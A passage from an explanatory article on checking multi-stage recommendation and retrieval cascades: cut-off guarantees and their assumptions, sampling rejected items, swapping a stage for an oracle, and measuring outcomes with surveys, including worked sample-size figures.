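| Statistical tests | 0.03% | 7.7% | 70 | 96.4% |

All three versions met both limits, but the one that let retrieval miss almost 10% had to return more documents and still found fewer of the best ones. The other two let retrieval miss much less than its limit allowed, which left ranking more freedom. However, Xu and colleagues chose the cut-offs only to shorten the final list. They didn't count the work of ranking all the documents that a loose retrieval stage passes on, though they note that engineers could add it. Allowing a loss of 20% after ranking shortened the final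 list from 68 documents to 58 in the first version.

The method assumes that new queries resemble the labelled ones. Suppose retrieval misses 5% of relevant documents on easy queries and 15% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average miss rate is 10%, which just meets a 10% limit. If hard queries grow to 80% of the total, the average rises to 13%.

It also assumes that loosening a cut-off never makes the loss worse. This is true when ranking returns every document above a fixed score, but not when it returns a top ten, because extra candidates can push good documents out. Jacob and colleagues found this with re-rankers. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any looser one. This restores the guarantee, but if the re-ranker does badly on very long lists, there may be no cut-off that meets the limit. Xu and colleagues expect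 similar methods to work for more than two stages, but tested only two.

### Showing users a sample of the rejects

Engineers can check a running cascade more directly by taking a random sample of the items a stage rejected and showing them to users, bypassing the later stages. If a share p of the rejects is good, the chance of finding at least one good item among n sampled items is 1 − (1 − p)^n. About 3/p items are enough for a 95% chance.

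| Share of rejects that are good | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample to measure the share to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 550 |
| 1% | 299 | about 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 61,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 6.1 million |

If engineers sample 300 of a stage's rejects and find no good ones, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all its rejects are good. That may still be too many. Kuaishou's coarse-ranking stage rejects 2,500 videos per request, and 1% of those would be 25 good videos, four times as many as the user sees. For retrieval, 1% of the rejects would be a million videos.

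Users' responses are also an imperfect sign that a video is good. If people respond to only half of the good videos they see, the sample has to be twice as large. If they also click on 5% of the bad ones, a single click doesn't prove that a video is good, and engineers have to compare response rates between large groups of videos.

Most of the sampled items will be poor, so platforms would want to show each user only a few. Letting these items compete at the next stage, instead of forcing them into the feed, hides any errors that the two stages share. Counting purchases from existing results has a similar problem. The hit rate of Taobao's live pre-ranking model was always 100% because every purchased item had already passed that model.

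Sampling the people a stage rejects requires a record of them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes a seven-stage process in which staff don't document the search keywords they choose and nobody records whom the search excludes. The agency therefore can't tell whether the people it shortlists are representative of those who were eligible.

Even a large random sample reveals little about very rare items of exceptional value. It also leaves out items that never entered the pool, such as videos that were never made because their creators gave up when the feed didn't show their earlier work.

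### Replacing one stage with an oracle

An oracle is a scorer that gives every item its true value. Engineers can approximate one on a small pool by asking people to judge every item carefully. They then replace one stage with the oracle, leave the others unchanged, and measure how much the final selection improves. In the eight-video example from the start, this gives the following results.

| Stages replaced | Shown | Total value |
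|---|---|---|
| None | B, D, E | 17 |
| Stage 2 | B, C, D | 20 |
| Stage 1, if stage 2 scores A correctly | A, B, D | 22 |
| Stage 1, if stage 2 underrates A as much as stage 1 did | B, C, D | 20 |
| Both | A, B, C | 24 |

Replacing both stages yields a gain of 7, but the gains from replacing each stage alone don't add up to 7. These separate gains total 8 if stage 2 scores A correctly, because either replacement alone removes E. They total only 6 if both stages underrate A, because A reaches the feed only when engineers replace both. Testing every combination of original and replaced stages would reveal this, but a four-stage cascade has 16 combinations.

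Gu and Sheng ran a limited audit of this kind when they put the ranking stage's click model and bids into pre-ranking, using the ranking stage in place of the oracle. The experiment could locate disagreements between the two stages but not the ranking model's own errors. People can identify those errors, but they can't judge 100 million videos. A test on a few hundred items can't reproduce the rare, extreme errors that appear when a model scores a very large pool, or show how the other stages would change after retraining on the improved selection.

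### Measuring an outcome that no stage optimises

To check the gap between the system metric and true value, engineers need a measure that no stage is tuned for, such as a next-day survey asking people whether they were glad they watched a video. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a job site whose models predict views, clicks and applications, while its real aim is to get people hired.

Such measures need large samples too. Suppose half of viewers say they were glad, and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points. They need about 9,800 answers from users of each version of the cascade. If 2% of people reply, they must ask 490,000 people per version.

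People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and a next-day survey misses regrets that take months to form. Surveys about the normal feed don't cover rejected items, though engineers can add a random sample of those. If engineers start choosing models by their survey scores, the survey becomes part of what the cascade optimises, and they will need another measure to check it.
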